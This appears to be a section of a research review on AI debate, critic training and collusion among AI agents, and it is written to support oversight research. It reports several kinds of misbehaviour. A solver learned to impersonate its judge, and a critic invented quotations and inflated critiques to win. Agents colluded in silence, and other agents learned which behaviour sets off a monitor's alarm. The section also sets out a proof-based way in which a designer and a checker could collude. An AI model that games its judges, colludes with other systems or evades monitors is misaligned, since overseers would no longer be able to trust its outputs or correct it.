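Khan and colleagues also tested a single adviser that argued for one answer, right or wrong, while the judge asked questions. People then got 78% right and the AI judge 54%, which was 10 and 22 points lower than in a debate between two opponents. At least on questions that a quotation could settle, using best-of-N to pick the most persuasive arguments made the judge less accurate with a single adviser but more accurate in a debate. The debate judge improved because the side with the right answer gained more from this selection.

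The results in the study by Carro and colleagues are weaker. People improved, but 58% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A weighted vote among judges did better, raising accuracy from 46% to 65%. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance, but the mixed results for AI judges matter because developers would mostly use AI judges to select attempts. Human judges have weaknesses too, and *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tests rhetorical tricks that exploit them. It used only debates in which the trick had already swayed an AI judge, so it can't show how often such tricks succeed.

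*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic helps an AI judge that can already see the task and the proposed answer. The critic could agree or disagree with the answer. Judges were scored from 0 to 100 on how well they recognised both right and wrong answers. Compared with hearing only from the answer's author, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge. It made no clear difference in the other two.

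The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairings. The gain came mainly from a drop of 7 to 10 points in the rate of false passes. Elasky and colleagues also found that further rounds of argument after the first critique added no measurable benefit. For choosing among finished attempts, a single review by a strong critic may therefore give most of the benefit of a full debate with much less computation.

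### Training a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to solve maths problems and to criticise solutions. A weaker model, which did not change during training, judged each solution by voting on it eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share, with a penalty for long critiques. The team knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

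Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. Thirty percent of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near that level. Training on the known answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed 45% of the gap between that result and the peak without a critic. The stable accuracy is more useful than the extra two points, because a developer without known answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

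The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. When the team weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and faults. Letting the solver reply offset much of the damage.

One version of the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them anyway because every vote against the solver raised its reward. A developer could instead pay a critic only for real faults. If it gains b for each real fault and loses f for each false alarm, it should report a suspected fault when the probability p that it is real satisfies

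p > f / (b + f)

If the reward for finding a real fault equals the penalty for a false alarm, the critic should report a fault when it is more than 50% sure. If the penalty is three times the reward, it should wait until it is 75% sure, and the developer will miss more faults.

This reward rule needs a way to tell which faults are real. For code, the critic can submit an input that makes the program fail. Kenton and colleagues found that without such evidence, the judge was the main obstacle. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately when it had access to the right answers in training, but it learned slowly when its reward depended on persuading the judge of the truth.

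In earlier studies, comparing solutions in pairs often picked better attempts. But when Kenton and colleagues trained a model against a pairwise judge, the model learned to exploit it faster than it exploited a judge that assessed one solution at a time. Their study covers only maths, where answers are clearly right or wrong. A critic may help less when the task is a design or a report, because plausible objections are harder to settle.

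### What works against human cartels

Idowu and colleagues review how people fight collusion and consider how each method could apply to AI agents. They group the methods into sanctions, leniency for informers, monitoring, market design and governance. Researchers have tested some of these on AI agents, but others remain proposals.

Sanctions reduce the gains from collusion. For AI agents, they could mean a lower reward, fewer tools or exclusion from later tasks. In a 2024 test by Chica and colleagues, pricing programs that learned by trial and error lost reward whenever they charged more than the market average. As the penalty grew, collusion fell almost to zero. But this rule applies whether or not sellers have colluded, so it would also penalise one that charges more for a better product. Outside a simulation, it can be hard to tell which agent or part of its training caused the collusion.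 A developer can also restart a penalised agent under a new name.

Leniency programmes encourage members of a cartel to inform on it. In 2016, the European Commission fined truck manufacturers €2.93 billion for fixing prices, but MAN, which had revealed the cartel, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. Suppose an agent gains G from a shared cheat, and discovery, which has probability a, costs it F. Reporting the cheat in return for immunity and a bounty B pays if

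B > G − a · F

With G = 1, a = 0.1 and F = 5, the bounty has to exceed 0.5. If the agent also believes there is a 20% chance that another agent will report first, the probability of discovery rises to 28%. Staying silent is then worth −0.4, so immunity alone is enough. Such programmes work because participants fear that others will inform, but copies of one model may have little reason to fear this if they expect each other to stay silent.

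Idowu and colleagues discuss leniency for AI agents only as a proposal. Under a scheme Banerjee suggested in 2023, if rivals retaliated against the first pricing program to cut its price, a regulator would guarantee that program's revenue. Agents might abuse such rewards by making false accusations or by taking turns to collude and inform. An agent may also have learned to collude without any internal representation of the behaviour as collusion. A reporting scheme also needs a clear way to reach a person, and some of the July agents did not see one.

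Monitoring is easier with AI agents than with people, because developers can record every message and action. But the records can be hard to interpret. Agents with similar training may act alike without coordinating, so a monitor needs to know what honest behaviour looks like in that setting. Agents can also learn what triggers an alarm. Idowu and colleagues recommend auditing at random as well as after alarms, so that agents can't predict every audit.

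Market design removes the conditions that collusion needs. Sealed bids stop bidders from signalling to each other, and delayed or combined results make it harder for colluders to detect and punish a member that defects. New entrants also help. When a fourth mobile operator entered the French market in 2012, the other three gave up their coordinated avoidance of cheap brands. Keppo's study of varied agents tests this approach with language models, and the fall in prices when pricing programs met unfamiliar partners also supports it. However, the same restrictions can prevent useful cooperation, and a design that works for prices may not work for software.

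Governance covers the people and procedures around the agents. A developer could have one team run the agents and another decide when to stop them. It could also change the models that act as overseers and test a system on a small scale before using it more widely. The evidence for these measures comes mainly from human institutions. A rule requiring an automatic stop would have ended the test that OpenAI's staff let continue in June 2026, but with thousands of agents, it could also halt a lot of harmless work.

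### Can different AI systems keep each other in check?

These measures all assume that at least some agents will not collude. Researchers disagree about whether that will remain true of much more capable systems.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that developers can avoid collusion even among systems with superhuman abilities. They can build many systems that differ in training, knowledge and purpose, give each a limited task, and have some check the work of others. A conspiracy would then need the support of every system that could expose it. If each of n systems independently exposes a plan with probability e, the plan stays secret with probability

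(1 − e)^n

With e = 0.2 and 20 systems, that is about 1%. The developer also controls what each system knows about the others. A system can't easily tell whether an offer to collude comes from a real partner or from a developer testing it. A system built for one task, with no memory, may have nothing to gain from a bargain that would benefit it only later.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that setting AI systems against each other stops working once they can reason well enough about each other's code. He imagines one system that designs a machine and another that checks the design, each with its own secret goal. The designer commits to sharing whatever it gains if the checker lets the design through. If the checker can verify that commitment by examining the designer, it benefits from approving a dangerous design. The two systems need no shared history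 or common goal, and people can't join the bargain because they can't verify such commitments.

A 2014 paper by Mihály Bárász, Yudkowsky and others gives this idea some mathematical support. It concerns the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray. Suppose two programs can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Let S be the statement that both cooperate. If there were a proof of S, each program would find it and cooperate, so S would be true. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a formal system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. Both programs therefore cooperate, even in a single round.

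This result means that running agents only once no longer protects against collusion. The earlier condition for collusion required future rounds in which agents could punish betrayal, but these programs rely on proof instead. However, the result assumes that each program can read the other's code and has enough time to search for a proof. Nobody can currently produce such a proof about a large neural network, and developers don't have to show one system another's parameters.

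Similar systems might not need proofs to coordinate. A copy of a model can expect another copy to make the same choice in the same situation, so 20 copies may in effect make a single decision. In Drexler's example, the plan would then stay secret 80% of the time instead of 1%. The July agents' shared silence fits this concern, but it is weak evidence against Drexler's proposal because those agents had similar training and tasks, and nobody had assigned any of them to check the others.

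The dispute depends partly on how different the systems would be. Developers train their models on overlapping data with similar methods, and Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. The dispute also depends on whether systems built for limited tasks would have goals of their own. Drexler thinks developers can get the work done with systems that lack such goals, while Yudkowsky expects systems capable of the hardest work to have them.

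Developers could test part of this now by planting offers to collude among agents built on different models and counting how many agents report them. Zeng and Rudzicz's experiments with secret tools suggest that the results would depend heavily on the wording of the offer. Refusals would also be hard to interpret, because an agent that suspects a test has reason to refuse even if it would accept the same offer from a real partner.
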